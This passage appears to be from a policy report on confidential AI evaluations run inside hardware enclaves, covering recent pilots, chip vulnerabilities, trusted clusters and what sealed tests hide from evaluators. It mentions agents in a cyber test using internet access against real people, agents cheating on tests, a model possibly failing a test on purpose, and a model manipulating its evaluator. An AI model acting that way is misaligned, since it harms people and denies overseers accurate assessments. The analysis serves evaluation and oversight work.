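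In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that researchers had done mutually confidential testing only with a small language model. That August, Google announced a pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model on unreleased prompts about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a second test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the model's weights, and Google never saw the prompts or the responses.

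The Google pilot didn't solve the distillation problem. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe a design that returns only combined results, but AVERI's staff decrypted the model's outputs and graded them by hand, so they could have kept the text. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the method mainly as a way to stop test questions from leaking into a model's training. The technical report gives no scores. Of the three pilots, only Schnabl and colleagues' was built to keep the answers from the evaluator, and it used a public model and public tests. None of the three tested an agent on a long task.

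### Whether the hardware would stop a state

An enclave protects its users as long as the company running the computers and the company that made the chips do not work together against them. In Google's pilot, the model's owner also ran the computers. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, and AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran the model. AVERI knowingly accepted the uninspected code, but a foreign state probably would not. If China tested an American model this way, the developer, the cloud company and the chip designers could all be American, and the US government might be able to pressure them all.

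Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the security features of current AI chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclaves and related security features, though a high count may partly reflect a careful search. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws in chips they have already sold. Scher and Thiergart add that Nvidia did not design its enclaves to withstand advanced physical attacks. They think secure evaluations between states could be several years away if existing chips have flaws that nobody can repair.

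Replacing insecure chips would be much cheaper for evaluations than for monitoring all of a country's AI. By Baker and colleagues' figures, replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. A sealed test of a model with a trillion weights might need only a few dozen chips, so two governments could afford to build special chips for it. They would also have to make enclaves work securely across many chips. The Google pilot used only one H100, and researchers in the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between chips in a larger cluster could reveal secrets about a model.

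Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each side can choose which result to trust. This makes forgery harder but theft easier. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking each of three enclaves. The attacker then has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking all three and so forging every result, but about a 27 per cent chance of breaking at least one, which is enough to steal what is inside.

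The machine's location determines who would be harmed most by a break-in. If the machine is in the evaluator's country, the evaluator's government could exploit a flaw to get the weights. An owner should therefore insist on keeping the machine in its own country, where a flaw would not expose the weights to the evaluator unless the machine could also be reached from outside. The evaluator would then face the greater risk, because the owner's government would have unlimited time to attack the machine and read the tests or forge the scores.

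Baker and colleagues describe a trusted cluster as an alternative that relies less on the chips. The evaluator would supply and operate the computers, and the owner would control the room around them. To protect the weights, the owner could block radio signals, search people as they left and check every outgoing message. It would also need to keep or destroy any part that had stored the weights. The evaluator could trust the scores because they came from its own machines. It could also compute the tested model's fingerprint itself, but it would still have to establish that the owner used the same model elsewhere.

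### What the evaluator cannot see

Schnabl and colleagues' MMLU result shows how a single score can mislead. The grading software could not read about one response in ten and counted each of these as wrong. When the researchers excluded them, the model's score rose from 51.4 to 57.4 per cent. They could find the problem because they controlled the whole experiment. An evaluator that received only the final score would not know about it, and in a test for dangerous abilities the same error would make the model look safer than it was.

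Evaluators have even more reason to read transcripts in agent tests, because a score alone can hide the refusals, faulty tool use and cheating described earlier. AISI has released a tool, Transect, to help evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Evaluators could not do this with a sealed test.

It would also prevent people from supervising the test as it ran. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and later introduced real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An enclave without an internet connection would prevent such incidents, but it could not run tests that give the agent a real attacker's online tools.

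Even without receiving any text, the evaluator can recover some of what it loses. For each attempt, the program could report whether the model succeeded, failed, refused, gave an unreadable answer or ran out of tokens. A report with five possible outcomes carries less than 2.4 bits, so reports on 1,000 attempts would fit in 300 bytes. The evaluator could also look for faults beforehand by trying the test on an open model, or on a mock version of the owner's model, which the pilots' software allows. These measures would catch only the faults that the evaluator anticipated or that the substitute model also triggered.

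An AI model inside the enclave could look for less predictable problems by reading the transcripts and answering fixed questions like those suggested earlier for reasoning traces. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two countries might even jointly build an "evaluations bot" that could run repeated experiments on the model being tested and fine-tune it. Both countries would need to trust the bot to be competent and to resist manipulation, including by the model it was testing. The owner would also have to limit what the bot could report, since it could write a useful description of anything it had read.

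If an evaluator changed its prompts after each round of scores, 20 rounds of 1,000 pass-or-fail results would still come to only 2.5 kilobytes, which limits the risk to secrecy. Getting approval would take more effort. Trask and colleagues say that the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review rather than computing. The two sides could save time by approving a program that accepts new prompts without another review, since the limit on its output would apply whatever the prompts were. But the evaluator would have to guess from the scores why the previous prompts had failed. Fine-tuning the model between rounds would require a more complicated program, and both sides would have to agree on what it could do.

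These problems make a low score much weaker evidence than a high one. If the model passes a well-designed secret test and the grading software can rule out cheating, its owner will find it hard to deny that it has the ability. If it fails, the prompts may have been poor or the software faulty, or the model may have failed on purpose. The enclave could therefore save the transcripts instead of erasing them, and encrypt them so that both sides' keys are needed to open them. If the evaluator doubted a low score, the two sides could open a random sample and read it on the owner's premises.
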